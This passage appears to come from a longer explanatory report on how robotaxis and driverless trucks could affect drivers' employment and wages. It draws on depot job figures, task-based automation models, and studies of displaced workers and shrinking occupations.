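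Waymo concedes that some jobs will be lost. Its representative Matthew Walsh told the Washington council that robotaxis would create demand for fleet managers and parts suppliers, and mentioned how many tyres the company uses. Waymo, which needs the council's permission to operate, also promised two service centres with hundreds of employees, according to Axios' *D.C. holds first hearing on legalizing Waymo and robotaxis* (2026). The city has about 35,000 gig workers, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Tyre use is a poor argument that robotaxis will create jobs, because the cars they replace also wear out tyres.

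### The jobs robotaxis create

Robotaxis still require human work. Leah Kaplan, a researcher quoted in GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025), describes the driver's job as splitting into remote operation, customer support, fleet maintenance and incident response. Ride-hail drivers do most of this work unpaid, between trips or at home, including cleaning their cars.

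The clearest numbers come from Nashville, where Lyft's subsidiary Flexdrive looks after Waymo's cars. Parks (2026), in *Flexdrive by Lyft’s Next Era of AV Fleet Management Starts in Nashville*, announced more than 70 full-time jobs and a depot with enough chargers for "hundreds" of vehicles. That would be about one job for every three cars if there are 200 cars, one for every four if there are 300, and one for every seven if there are 500.

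The next table compares the work at such a depot with the driving it would replace. It assumes 300 cars, Uber's ratio of four drivers per car, 152 trips per car per week, and two trips per hour for each human driver.

| | Human drivers replaced | Depot jobs | Depot jobs as a share of driving work |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,200 | 70 | 6% |
| Hours a week | 22,800 | 2,800 | 12% |

The share of hours is higher because depot staff work full time and most drivers don't. If half of the robotaxi trips were new rather than taken from drivers, both percentages would double, but the depot would still employ far fewer people than the robotaxis displaced.

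Remote assistance adds few jobs. At the California rate of about four interventions per 100 rides, and again assuming five minutes for each, the 300 cars would need about 150 hours of help a week, which is the work of four full-time staff. Waymo would need several times that number to cover nights and busy periods. These staff could also work from a different city, so a displaced Nashville driver might never see the job advertised.

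Lyft interviews current and former drivers first, and they filled half of the first full-time roles in Nashville. If that share holds, about 35 of the 70 jobs will go to drivers, or 3% of the 1,200 in the table.

An advertisement for Lyft's *Fleet Operations Associate (Afternoon & Overnight Shift)* listed a salary of $40,769, or $19.60 an hour for a 40-hour week. That is close to the median of $20.24 for taxi drivers on a payroll. The job may be a better deal than it looks compared with ride-hail driving, because workers don't have to supply a car and know their weekly hours in advance. But an overnight shift would be much less useful to someone who needs to work around school pick-up.

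Former drivers whom Business Insider interviewed at the depot liked the change. Chauncy Thompson, who now inspects, charges and cleans the cars, strongly preferred the new job and mentioned its steady hours. Jonathan Baines, who had driven for Lyft for over a decade, missed talking to passengers but enjoyed the depot work more. Landymore (2026) noted in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* that Lyft arranged the interviews, so unhappy employees were unlikely to be among them.

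### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could adapt the method An and colleagues used in Seattle, and could use the same source of data. They would follow individual drivers across all the apps and calculate how much of each person's driving before the robotaxis arrived was in areas the robotaxis later entered. If robotaxis reduce earnings, the drivers who had relied most on those areas should lose more than others in the same months. The study would need to track trips, waiting time, hours and pay after expenses together, because any one of them can be misleading on its own.

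Comparing drivers in central San Francisco with drivers in Oakland would understate the damage if those who lose trips in San Francisco go to Oakland and make drivers there wait longer for trips. Researchers would therefore need to include drivers in similar cities without robotaxis. They would also have to follow people who quit, which an earnings app can't do. Tax records could show whether former drivers found work that paid as well as driving.

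Researchers could compare ride-hail drivers' work before and after Waymo started service in different parts of California. Waymo's suspension of freeway driving in 2026 may be even more useful to study, because it returned trips to human drivers that Waymo could no longer make quickly, and its timing had nothing to do with how much drivers were earning. If drivers waited less between trips during the suspension and more after it ended, that would be strong evidence that robotaxis were taking their work. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a study.

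## Why can automation lower the pay of workers without degrees?

Automation lowers the pay of workers without degrees when machines take over some of their tasks and demand for their other work doesn't grow enough to make up for it. Pay can also fall for people who have never driven for a living, because displaced drivers compete with them for warehouse and delivery jobs. Customers and the owners of the machines gain, possibly by more than the workers lose, but most of them are not the workers whose pay falls.

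### How the task model works

Economists often study this question with a task model. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2025), by Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Yale, sets out a recent version. In it, the economy is a long list of tasks, such as steering a truck, strapping down a load or sending an invoice. Different groups of workers are better at different tasks, and machines can do some of the tasks too.

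Employers give each task to the worker or machine that does it most cheaply. A driver who costs $55 an hour and covers 55 miles in that time costs $1 a mile. If someone invents a machine that drives for 90 cents a mile, employers will use the machine instead.

The driver and many people with similar skills then have to find other work, so employers can fill their remaining jobs at lower pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. The productivity effect works in the opposite direction, because cheaper freight leaves customers with money to spend on other things, which raises demand for every group of workers, including those who lost no tasks.

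The losses also spread to other workers. A former trucker who will stock shelves for less than the going rate may get a job that would otherwise have gone to a woman without a degree or a younger man. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these ripple effects. They shift part of the loss from the group whose tasks were automated to groups whose tasks weren't.

The displacement effect, unlike the productivity effect, doesn't depend on how much money the machine saves. At Aurora's announced prices, a driverless truck probably saves about 6% of a carrier's costs on a 1,000-mile haul, leaving out fuel, but it displaces the driver as completely as a truck that saved 60%. A machine only slightly cheaper than a worker is therefore bad for wages, since it removes the task and adds little new demand.

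### A worked example for men without degrees

Without ripple effects, Acemoglu and Restrepo's wage equation is simple enough to work by hand. In slightly different notation, it is

Δ*w* = (Δ*y* − *d*) ÷ *λ* − *r* × *d*

The example below applies it to non-college men when machines take over a quarter of driving tasks.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Δ*w* | Change in the group's average pay | To be calculated |
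| Δ*y* | Growth in the economy's total output because of the automation | 1% |
| *d* | Share of the group's work that machines take over | 2% |
| *λ* | How easily the economy can use more of one task in place of another (0 means it can't) | 0.5 |
| *r* | How far pay in the automated jobs exceeded what the same workers could earn elsewhere | 35% |

The value of *d* assumes that driving makes up 8% of the work non-college men do, so a quarter of it is 2%. The values of Δ*y* and *λ* are also assumptions. The 35% premium is Acemoglu and Restrepo's average for jobs that American employers automated between 1980 and 2016, and the premium for driving jobs may be larger or smaller.

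The result is (1 − 2) ÷ 0.5 − 0.35 × 2 = −2.7, or a pay cut of 2.7%. The productivity effect raises pay by 2%, the displacement effect lowers it by 4%, and the loss of better-paid jobs lowers it by another 0.7%. A man earning $50,000 a year would lose $1,350 a year if everyone in the group took the average percentage cut.

The 2% of men whose jobs disappear lose their pay premium and part of their basic pay, which leaves them about 27% worse off. The other 98% lose 2% of their pay, though most of them have never driven a truck or taxi. Groups that did no driving gain 2%.

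The loss is large compared with the amount of work automated because *λ* is below 1. Warehouses need a limited number of people to strap down loads, and they won't hire many more unless pay falls a lot. If *λ* were 0.8, the average loss would be just under 2%. With *λ* at 0.5, output would have to grow by 2.35% for non-college men to break even, which is a large gain to expect from a technology that replaces 2% of one group's work.

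Ripple effects would shift part of the displacement loss to other groups through competition for jobs. If a quarter of the 4% loss shifted this way, non-college men would bear the remaining 3 points. They would still bear the full 0.7% loss from losing unusually good jobs, because a trucker who loses such a job can't pass that loss on to anyone.

The model assumes that everyone finds another job, so lower pay is the only cost it includes. It therefore understates the losses of workers who spend months unemployed.

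### How much of the rise in inequality automation explains

In 2022, Acemoglu and Restrepo tested an earlier version of the model that did not include wage premiums. They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and whether they were born in the United States, and compared the groups' wage growth between 1980 and 2016.

No survey records which workers lost which tasks to machines, so economists estimated this task displacement in two steps. They first calculated how much automation had reduced the share of each industry's income that went to wages. They then assigned that reduction to the groups of workers who did the most routine work in the industry. A group had high estimated task displacement if many of its members had done routine jobs in industries that automated quickly.

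Displacement explained between 50% and 70% of the differences in wage growth between groups. Acemoglu and Restrepo couldn't observe displacement directly. Their measure relies on declines in industries' wage shares, which can also happen when firms move work abroad or raise their profit margins. They checked for several such causes.

The 2025 version covers the same years and adds wage premiums to the analysis. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation accounts for 52% of the increase in inequality between groups since 1980. Of that, 42 percentage points come from the fall in demand for workers' tasks and 10 from the loss of jobs that pay a premium.

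These estimates are good evidence that automation can hold down the pay of workers without degrees for decades, but they aren't evidence about driving. In those years machines took over tasks such as welding and painting in factories and clerical work in offices, while almost nobody lost a driving job to a machine before 2016.

### Why employers automate well-paid jobs first

If a machine can do two jobs equally well, an employer saves more by automating the one that pays more. Workers who earn more because of a rare skill can probably find another job that pays for it, but those who earn more because of a union contract, a licence or a company's pay policy usually can't find another job that pays as well.

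Suppose a dockworker earns $40 an hour under a union contract and could earn $28 elsewhere, and a machine can do the same work for $35 an hour. The port operator saves $5 an hour by buying the machine, while the dockworker loses $12. The economy is $7 an hour worse off, because it spends $35 on work that the dockworker could have done with time worth $28. If dock wages had been $28, the operator would have kept the worker.

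Acemoglu and Restrepo tested for this pattern in two ways. Within each group of workers, the theory predicts that automation should hurt people on middling-to-high pay most, because the lowest-paid have no premium to lose and some of the best jobs cannot be automated. As predicted, the largest losses fell between the 70th and 95th percentiles of each group's pay. They also used several indirect measures of a job's premium, such as how rarely people quit and how much pay they lost after a layoff. Groups more exposed to automation had moved out of high-premium jobs faster than others.

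Automation saved enough money to raise productivity by 3% between 1980 and 2016, but the loss of jobs that paid a wage premium cancelled an estimated 60% to 90% of that gain. The estimate assumes that premiums stay fixed, so a union never accepts a cut to $35 an hour to keep the machine out. Some unions do accept lower pay to save jobs, which would reduce the share of the gain that was lost.

Acemoglu and Restrepo give no estimate for freight, but two groups of truck drivers fit the theory well. In Viscelli's figures, drivers who ran between the terminals of less-than-truckload firms earned 21 cents a mile more than those who hauled standard truckload freight, or about $22,600 a year over 108,000 miles. The 21-cent gap is more than twice the 8 cents a mile that a driverless truck probably saves when it replaces a driver on median pay.

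Much of the pay gap between less-than-truckload and truckload drivers looks like a real premium. It can't be compensation for nights away from home, because truckload drivers, who earn less, spend more nights on the road. Less-than-truckload drivers also quit far less often, and people tend to stay in a job that pays more than they could get elsewhere. Some of the gap must reflect experience, though, because better-paying employers can choose drivers with clean records.

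Terminal-to-terminal runs are also well suited to self-driving trucks. The trailer starts and ends in the company's own yard, where staff already couple and inspect trailers, so the carrier avoids most of the cost of a transfer hub. Drivers on these runs should therefore be among the first to lose their jobs.

Union contracts can delay the automation of well-paid jobs. The contract that raises a driver's or crane operator's pay can also forbid the employer to use the machine that would replace them. A job that pays a premium and has this protection may outlast a badly paid job without it, at least until the contract runs out. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model leaves out these bans, so it shows which jobs employers have the strongest reason to automate, but a union may still be able to stop them.

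### Which tasks go, and which remain

In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson of MIT argue that automation's effect on an occupation's pay depends on whether machines take over its hard tasks or its easy ones, and that counting lost tasks misses this important distinction.

The theory is based on two assumptions: people who can do a hard task can also do easier ones, but not the other way round, and each worker has to do every task in the job that a machine doesn't. If a task requires training, people without that training therefore can't do the job, and the limited supply of workers keeps pay higher. If a machine takes over the hard task, more people can do the job, so employment rises and pay falls. If it takes over an easy task, workers spend more time on the hard ones, and pay rises but fewer people qualify.

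Autor and Thompson illustrate this with accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who both lost routine tasks to computers. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, while inventory clerks lost the checking and calculating that had required some training and were left with counting and stocking.

| Occupation | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
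|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Adjusted for inflation, accounting clerks' pay rose by 39%, while inventory clerks' pay fell by 13%. The number of accounting clerks fell by almost a third, and the number of inventory clerks nearly tripled. A model that counted only lost tasks would have predicted similar results for both occupations.

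Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. Occupations that lost expert tasks tended to see relative pay fall and employment rise, while those that lost simple tasks tended to see the opposite. They identified the lost tasks by comparing official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018, and rated each task's difficulty by its vocabulary, assuming that specialist work uses rare words specific to one field.

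Some of this could have other causes. If the least skilled accounting clerks lost their jobs, average pay would have risen even if nobody got a raise. Autor and Thompson also concede that employment may have fallen because businesses had a limited need for accounting. And rare words are an imperfect sign of difficulty in manual work. For example, "fifth wheel" is an unusual term for a coupling that a learner can master in a few weeks.

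Autor and Thompson's theory contradicts Acemoglu and Restrepo less than it first seems to, because Autor and Thompson follow occupations while Acemoglu and Restrepo follow groups of people. If a clerk without a degree lost her job in 1995, Acemoglu and Restrepo would count that as a loss for non-college women, even if pay rose for the clerks who stayed.

#### Taxi drivers and satellite navigation

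Taxi driving is the clearest transport example. Drivers once had to spend years learning a city's streets, but satellite navigation gave the same knowledge to anyone with a phone. *Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise* (Autor, 2024) cites London taxi drivers and the navigation app Waze as a case of technology making valuable expertise irrelevant. According to lecture slides from MIT (2026), the number of American taxi drivers rose by 209% between 2000 and 2018. Pay in the occupation fell, as the theory predicts.

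Uber and Lyft also let drivers work without a taxi licence or medallion, which many cities had limited in number. That alone would have brought in more drivers and reduced pay. Its effect is hard to separate from that of navigation software, because without the software, ride-hail apps would have struggled to use untrained drivers.

Robotaxis are different because they take over the driving itself. The theory assumes that one worker does all the remaining tasks, but nobody has to stay in the car. Depot staff do the cleaning and charging, and few of the former drivers get those jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, in which workers lose their work and look for other jobs, fits this case better.

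#### What the theory predicts for truckers

For truckers, the prediction depends on which parts of the job take the most skill. Most drivers would probably say that backing a trailer into a tight dock takes more skill than holding a lane on an interstate. If driverless trucks take over highway driving and leave docking and city driving to people, the average skill required rises, and by Autor and Thompson's reasoning pay should rise too. That would contradict Viscelli's forecast of low-paid work at transfer hubs.

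Viscelli's forecast seems more likely to be right. In the theory, pay rises because few people can do the remaining tasks. But every displaced long-haul driver already has the licence and can back up a trailer, so the first hub jobs would have plenty of qualified applicants. Pay might recover years later if carriers stopped training beginners and experienced drivers became scarce.

### When firms that buy machines keep their workers

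Firms that automate often don't cut jobs. Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri studied Finnish manufacturers that received government subsidies for new technology, such as robots and computer-controlled machine tools. These firms invested much more than similar firms without the subsidy, and then employed more people. The education of their workforce hardly changed, so they weren't replacing non-college workers with graduates.

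The Finnish firms mostly used the machines to make new products or win new customers, and relatively few tried to make the same goods with fewer workers. This is a serious objection to the idea that buying machines means cutting jobs. It is also a reason to be cautious about the 2% in the worked example, which is a single figure for all automation.

Drivers have less reason to be reassured, because a driverless truck mostly provides the same service, moving a trailer from one city to another, without a driver. Faster trips do make some new services possible, such as same-day delivery from Fort Worth to Phoenix, and carriers that offer them may well hire more planners and mechanics. But a study of individual firms can miss job losses at other firms. If a carrier with driverless trucks wins business from ten small competitors, its own employment could rise while the industry's falls.

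Lower prices can also save jobs by raising demand. Taylor and Waschik (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of Automation in Long-Haul Trucking Using USAGE-Hwy*, cite James Bessen's finding that automation has increased employment in industries where customers bought far more as prices fell. But if machines took over 80% of the driving in long-haul trucking, freight would have to grow to five times its current volume to keep every driver employed.

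### A model of driverless long-haul trucking

Catherine Taylor, of a US Department of Transportation research centre, and Robert Waschik, of Victoria University in Melbourne, tried to estimate how much driverless trucks would increase freight and how they would affect drivers. They used a model of the whole US economy, in which prices and wages adjust each year until supply matches demand, to compare futures with and without driverless trucks.

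The estimate starts with about 539,000 long-haul drivers in 2018, counting those whose trucks operated more than 200 miles from base. It assumes that machines could eventually replace 80% of them, with people still handling hazardous loads, valuable goods and border crossings. A truck lasts nine years, so a carrier that adopts the technology converts a ninth of its fleet each year. Driverless equipment adds $100,000 to the price of a truck at first and $50,000 later. The carrier saves the driver's pay, about 5% of its fuel and, because the trucks can run almost nonstop, 45% of their cost.

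The model has three adoption paths for driverless trucks, all starting in 2021. After ten years, 95% of trucking firms have begun to adopt them in the fast case, 60% in the medium case and 30% in the slow case. The table compares the fast and slow cases with a future without driverless trucks.

| Result | Fast adoption | Slow adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain in jobs across the economy, 2021–50 | 48,300 | 35,800 |
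| Annual gain in welfare by 2050, in 2018 prices | $63 billion | $47 billion |
| Layoffs of long-haul drivers | Up to almost 10,000 a year for five years | None |

Welfare here means household consumption plus the value of fewer road deaths and injuries. Total output is 0.35% to 0.4% higher by 2050, depending on the path. Average real wages rise by half a percent at most, because carriers' investment gives the economy more equipment per worker, which makes labour more productive.

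Trucking grows but employs fewer people. By 2050, firms that haul for hire move about 8% more freight with 17% to 20% fewer employees, including office staff. Companies that run their own trucks lose only 4% to 5% of their trucking employees, because few of their drivers work long distances.

Railways lose 10.5% of their output in the fast case as customers switch to trucks. If rail employment fell by the same proportion, about 11,000 rail workers would lose their jobs. Driverless trucks could therefore eliminate some of the best-paid transport jobs for workers without degrees, even if trains are not automated.

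### What happens to the drivers in the model

Taylor and Waschik conclude that layoffs "should not be a significant concern". In the medium and slow cases, enough drivers leave each year for carriers to reduce their driver numbers without layoffs. In the fast case, layoffs begin in 2032 and peak at about 1.4% of the long-haul drivers there would otherwise be.

They expect the laid-off drivers to find short-haul work. With 10.5% of drivers leaving the occupation each year, short-haul trucking would have had nearly 138,000 vacancies in 2018, many times the number of layoffs. But other applicants would have filled most of those vacancies anyway. A laid-off driver who takes one leaves another applicant without a job, and the model doesn't include what happens to that applicant.

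It also leaves out a much larger group, the people who would have become long-haul drivers without automation. By 2050, carriers in the model hire about 20,000 long-haul drivers a year with automation, compared with about 110,000 without it. The remaining 90,000 people a year have to find other work, and many will apply for the same short-haul vacancies.

Taylor and Waschik's bigger omission is pay. They treat a long-haul driver who finds a short-haul job as having no problem, even if the new job pays $11,000 a year less, as Viscelli's figures suggest local delivery did. Their average wage covers all workers, so it can rise while drivers' pay falls. Their findings are reasonable evidence against mass unemployment among truckers, but they provide very little evidence about the pay loss that most worried Viscelli, as well as Acemoglu and Restrepo.

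The projected dates have already proved too early. In the fast path, about a quarter of the long-haul fleet, or some 169,000 trucks, is driverless by 2027, while Aurora planned to have 200 driverless trucks at the end of 2026. The delay makes layoffs less likely for now, because more of today's drivers will retire first, but it doesn't change the pay of the jobs that remain.

### Who gets the gains

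If $63 billion were shared equally among 330 million Americans, each person would get about $190 per year. A trucker who moved to local delivery would lose about $11,000, and the $190 would offset only a small part of that loss.

The gains could still cover the losses many times over. If automation eliminated 80% of the 539,000 long-haul jobs and each lost job cost someone $11,000 a year, the total loss would be about $4.7 billion a year, less than a tenth of the $63 billion in gains. But the market doesn't provide compensation, because a shipper that saves money on freight has no reason to share the savings with former drivers.

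The $63 billion estimate may be too high, however, because Taylor and Waschik's model leaves out the waste that Acemoglu and Restrepo find when employers automate premium jobs. If lost premiums cancelled 60% to 90% of the gain in trucking too, it would shrink to between $6 billion and $25 billion. The reduction is probably smaller, since truckload drivers have small premiums, but terminal-to-terminal drivers could lose a lot.

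The model also assumes that driverless equipment is cheap and trucking is competitive, so carriers pass most of their savings on to customers. An extra $50,000 for a truck that lasts nine years is less than $6,000 a year before interest, while Aurora's subscription would cost $170,000 a year for a truck that runs 200,000 miles. Part of that fee covers costs such as remote staff and support, but any profit goes to shareholders.

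Shoppers would barely notice the savings at current prices. Eight cents a mile comes to $80 on a 1,000-mile trip, or a fifth of a cent per pound on a 40,000-pound load of groceries. Poorer households spend a larger share of their income on goods, so cheaper freight should help them more in percentage terms, but the gain would still be very small.

Manufacturers that ship heavy goods have more to gain. In Taylor and Waschik's fast case, output in the late 2040s is 2.2% higher in chemicals, 1.9% higher in metal products and 1.2% higher in food manufacturing, while output in medical services is unchanged. Some of this growth would create jobs for non-college workers, but a new job at a chemical plant in Louisiana would do little for a 55-year-old trucker in Nebraska.

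Cheaper rides could matter more to the people who use them. A taxi driver on the median wage costs about $2.70 per passenger mile, or $13.50 on a five-mile trip, so saving riders even half of that would be a large discount. People who can't drive or can't afford a car would benefit most, and many of them are workers without degrees.

Passengers have seen little of this money so far. In Gridwise's data, competition from Waymo didn't lower San Francisco's median fare, though it may have prevented an increase that occurred elsewhere. Human drivers may have received some of the benefit instead, through lower platform fees, but that will last only while Uber and Lyft need them.

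## What happens to workers when their occupation shrinks?

Workers who lose a long-held job in a mass layoff typically earn less for decades. Workers whose occupation shrinks slowly lose much less on average, because many find other jobs before being laid off. People who would have joined the occupation later may lose little, as long as other occupations are growing.

A carrier that buys driverless trucks might close a terminal and dismiss the drivers there, give its remaining drivers fewer miles, and stop hiring beginners. Studies of mass layoffs cover only dismissed workers, so applying their results to everyone in trucking would greatly overstate the cost.

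### Losing a long-held job

The classic study, *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992), used wage records for one in twenty Pennsylvania workers from 1974 to 1986 to follow people who had spent at least six years with one employer. Some of them left during a mass layoff, when the firm's employment fell more than 30% below its late-1970s peak. Six years later, these people were earning 25% less than if they had kept their jobs, judging by similar workers who did. Their earnings stopped recovering after the third year.

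The losses began about three years before the layoff, partly because troubled firms sent people home temporarily. A study that compared pay just before and just after the layoff would therefore have missed almost half the loss.

Workers from transport, communications and utilities did worse than most. Five years after leaving their jobs, they were losing $9,060 a year in earnings, while workers from finance and services were losing $2,530. The median worker in the study had earned about $23,000 a year before leaving. The transport figure also includes people from telephone and power companies, so it is weak evidence about truckers specifically. But outside manufacturing, even workers who found a job in the same narrow industry lost 18%, so a laid-off driver could lose pay despite finding work at another carrier.

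Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used national Social Security records to study men aged 50 or younger who, in a mass layoff between 1980 and 2005, lost a job they had held for at least three years. Over the next 20 years, the average man lost the equivalent of 1.7 years of his previous pay, or 12% of what he would otherwise have earned. Both figures give less weight to later losses.

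Timing mattered a great deal. Men lost 1.4 years of pay if they were laid off when unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. Losing a job to a driverless truck would therefore hurt a driver more in a recession than in a boom. Place matters too, although Jacobson and colleagues estimated that a labour market as strong as Philadelphia's would have reduced the average long-term loss in Pennsylvania by only 30%.

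Employers may dismiss their weakest workers first, and those workers' earnings might have fallen behind anyway. To check this, economists compared everyone at firms with mass layoffs, including the people who kept their jobs, with everyone at other firms. Davis and von Wachter report that this gave very similar results. Adding people who left their jobs for other reasons to the comparison group reduces the estimated earnings loss by about a quarter, but the loss remains large.

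Most job losses are less serious than those in mass layoffs. In Pennsylvania, people who left firms that had no mass layoff recovered within three to five years, though some had quit.

The studies also cover only workers with several years at one employer, which excludes much of long-haul trucking because turnover at truckload carriers is high. The results apply much better to less-than-truckload drivers, who tend to stay for years. Losses rise somewhat with time in the job, and men with six or more years lost 2.0 years of pay.

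### Why the losses last

*Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska, 2023) attributes 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. Braxton and Taska used online job advertisements to measure how the skills required in each occupation had changed. Workers who lacked the new skills moved to occupations where they could still use their old ones, but for less pay. The result came mainly from people leaving the occupations most exposed to technological change.

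A trucker who takes a job driving a delivery van fits this description well, but is worse off because retraining is less likely to lead back to the old occupation. In Braxton and Taska's account, employers are still creating jobs in the old occupation, and a worker who learned the new skills could take one. A driverless truck removes most of the trucker's job, so retraining could return only a few drivers to long-haul work, for example as remote support staff.

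Losing a high-paying employer seems to matter less. *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses* (2020) studied people who lost jobs in the Great Recession and found that most of their lost earnings came from lower hourly pay. Only 11% of the lost earnings came from losing an employer that paid more than others. The rest came mainly from the loss of specific skills or of a job that suited the worker unusually well. Drivers who run between less-than-truckload terminals may be an exception, since Viscelli's figures put their pay far above other truckers' pay.

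### Effects on health

Layoffs can also shorten lives. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the Pennsylvania wage records to death records through 2006. Among men who had held their jobs for years, death rates in the year after a mass layoff were 50% to 100% higher than expected. The increase shrank but was still 10% to 15% after twenty years. If the increase lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would die 1 to 1.5 years earlier.

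The first-year increase is less dramatic in absolute terms because few working-age men die in a given year. If three in every thousand would normally die, a rise of 50% to 100% means 1.5 to 3 extra deaths per thousand.

Sick workers may be more likely to lose their jobs, which would make layoffs look more dangerous than they are. So Sullivan and von Wachter also compared whole firms, including the workers who stayed, and again found higher mortality where employment had fallen sharply. They estimate that lower average earnings could explain 50% to 75% of the long-run increase in mortality, and less stable earnings another 20% to 25%. The link between earnings and mortality is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that replacing the lost income would prevent the deaths.

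Pennsylvania in the early 1980s was close to a worst case, with a deep recession and unusually large pay losses. Results from other countries are mixed. Swedish men who lost their jobs when workplaces closed had higher death rates for up to four years, but researchers in Finland found no such effect. These findings are even harder to apply to truckers, because long-haul driving is dangerous and a driver who leaves it avoids that risk.

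### Transport workers who lost jobs in 2023–2025

The most recent American data come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), a survey of people who lost jobs because their employer closed or moved, had too little work, or abolished their position. Between 2023 and 2025, 213,000 transport and material-moving workers lost a job they had held for at least three years. This table shows what they and others were doing in January 2026.

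| Group | Working | Unemployed | Not looking for work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport workers, three or more years in the lost job | 65.4% | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| All workers, three or more years in the lost job | 66.1% | 18.3% | 15.7% |
| Transport workers, any length of time in the lost job | 58.3% | 23.6% | 18.1% |
| All workers, any length of time in the lost job | 67.6% | 19.3% | 13.1% |

Long-serving transport workers were about as likely as others to have found work, but more of those without a job had stopped looking. Transport workers with less than three years in the job did much worse. Subtracting the first row of the table from the third implies that about 54% of them were working, compared with 69% of short-serving workers overall.

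The survey's figures on pay are encouraging. Among people who had lost full-time jobs in transport and utilities and found new ones, 69% of those who reported their pay were earning at least as much as before, compared with 49% across all industries. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys about 60,000 households nationwide, so the transport figure probably rests on a couple of dozen people. The figure also compares new pay with pay in the lost job, which may already have been falling.

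Very few of these workers could have lost their jobs to driverless trucks. Trucking was in a slump, and Kingston reported that its payrolls fell by 125,200 between January 2023 and January 2026. The survey is most useful as a baseline for what happens to transport workers who lose jobs for reasons other than automation.

### Staying in an occupation that shrinks slowly

*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence on what happens to a driver whose occupation shrinks gradually over twenty years, which layoff studies can't show. The study used American records to identify occupations whose employment had fallen by at least 25% since the mid-1980s, and found that the matching Swedish occupations had also shrunk. It then followed some 877,000 Swedes who were aged 25 to 36 in 1985 until 2013, comparing people in those occupations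 with similar people in others.

Workers in declining occupations earned 2% to 5% less over the 28 years and lost between two and six months of employment. The lower figures come from comparing people in similar occupations and industries. Workers who had been in the bottom third of their occupation's pay range in 1985 lost 8% to 11% of their earnings and more than a year of employment.

Most workers coped by changing occupations. Those in declining occupations were about half as likely as other workers to be in the same occupation 28 years later. Firms could also cut jobs by hiring fewer newcomers and letting older workers retire. Edin and colleagues give this as a likely reason why the losses were smaller than after layoffs. Workers who choose when to leave can find another job before they go.

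Sweden is an optimistic guide for American drivers for two reasons. First, it spends heavily on helping people change jobs, although average losses in American data were similarly modest, if less precisely estimated. The second and bigger concern is speed, because the strictest comparisons showed no loss in the first five to ten years, and a fast rollout of driverless trucks could be mostly over by then.

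The 25% threshold, applied to national employment, could also miss a severe decline in one area or specialty. If driverless trucks eliminated Viscelli's 294,000 exposed jobs, heavy-truck employment would fall by only 14%, because local and long-haul drivers share an occupational code. Trucking would not count as a declining occupation, even though most long-haul jobs at large carriers would be gone.

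#### When an employer automates

In *What happens to workers at firms that automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) used Dutch records to identify years when a firm's spending on automation jumped, and to follow people who had already worked there for at least three years. Over the next five years, those workers lost a total of 9% of one year's earnings, which would be $5,400 on a salary of $60,000.

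The average covers all of these long-serving workers, including those who kept their jobs. It could mean everyone lost a little, or that one worker in ten lost 90% of a year's pay. The loss came from days without work. Unlike the American layoff studies, a 2020 draft by Bessen and colleagues found no sign that daily pay fell. Benefits replaced only part of the lost income, and older workers became more likely to retire early.

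In the Netherlands, losses were larger for older workers, employees of small firms and people with a mid-level education. This is some of the only direct evidence on schooling, because the Pennsylvania records don't include education and the Swedish study mainly compares people with the same amount of it. The Dutch middle level includes vocational training, so this group is more like American truckers than like people who never finished school.

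The Dutch sample covers more than 3,000 transport and storage firms, but their automation was modest, with average spending of €907 per worker each year on automation services for systems such as warehouse software. Aurora's subscription would cost about $170,000 a year for a truck that does the work of two drivers. A carrier that spends that much expects to save whole salaries, so its drivers will probably lose more than 9% of a year's pay.

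### People who never enter the occupation

The clearest study of people who would otherwise have entered a shrinking occupation is *Answering the Call of Automation* (James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, 2024), which covers telephone operators. In the early twentieth century, operators connected calls by hand, and the job was one of the most common for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the US network. Because cities switched in different years, Feigenbaum and Gross could separate the effect of the machines from national trends.

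Mechanical switching eliminated most telephone operator jobs in a city. Ten years after it arrived, women who had been operators at the time were more likely than operators in other cities to be in a lower-paying occupation or to have stopped working. Young women who came of working age afterwards were just as likely to have a job as young women had been before. Employers were hiring more typists and secretaries, and restaurants and other services were also growing.

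The later cohorts had not yet trained for an occupation or built up seniority in one, so they could apply for whatever jobs were available. Their prospects depended on there being such jobs, and office work happened to be expanding quickly. Employment rates are an incomplete measure of how they fared because they leave out wages, which the US census didn't record until 1940. Some of the women who became waitresses might have earned more as switchboard operators.

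An 18-year-old who can't become a trucker is in a similar position to these women. In Taylor and Waschik's model, about 90,000 people a year would eventually have to find work other than long-haul driving. Most would probably find it, but they might earn less. The loss would be small if construction firms or repair shops were hiring and larger if the main option was moving freight by hand.

### Why a 55-year-old may lose more than a 25-year-old

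How much losses differ between age groups depends heavily on how economists measure them. This table gives Davis and von Wachter's estimates for men who lost a job in a mass layoff after holding it for at least three years.

| Age at layoff | Loss in years of previous pay | Loss as a share of future earnings | Years of earnings counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21–30 | 2.1 | 9.8% | 20 |
| 31–40 | 1.2 | 7.7% | 20 |
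| 41–50 | 1.8 | 15.9% | 15 |
| 51–60 | 1.8 | 24.0% | 10 |

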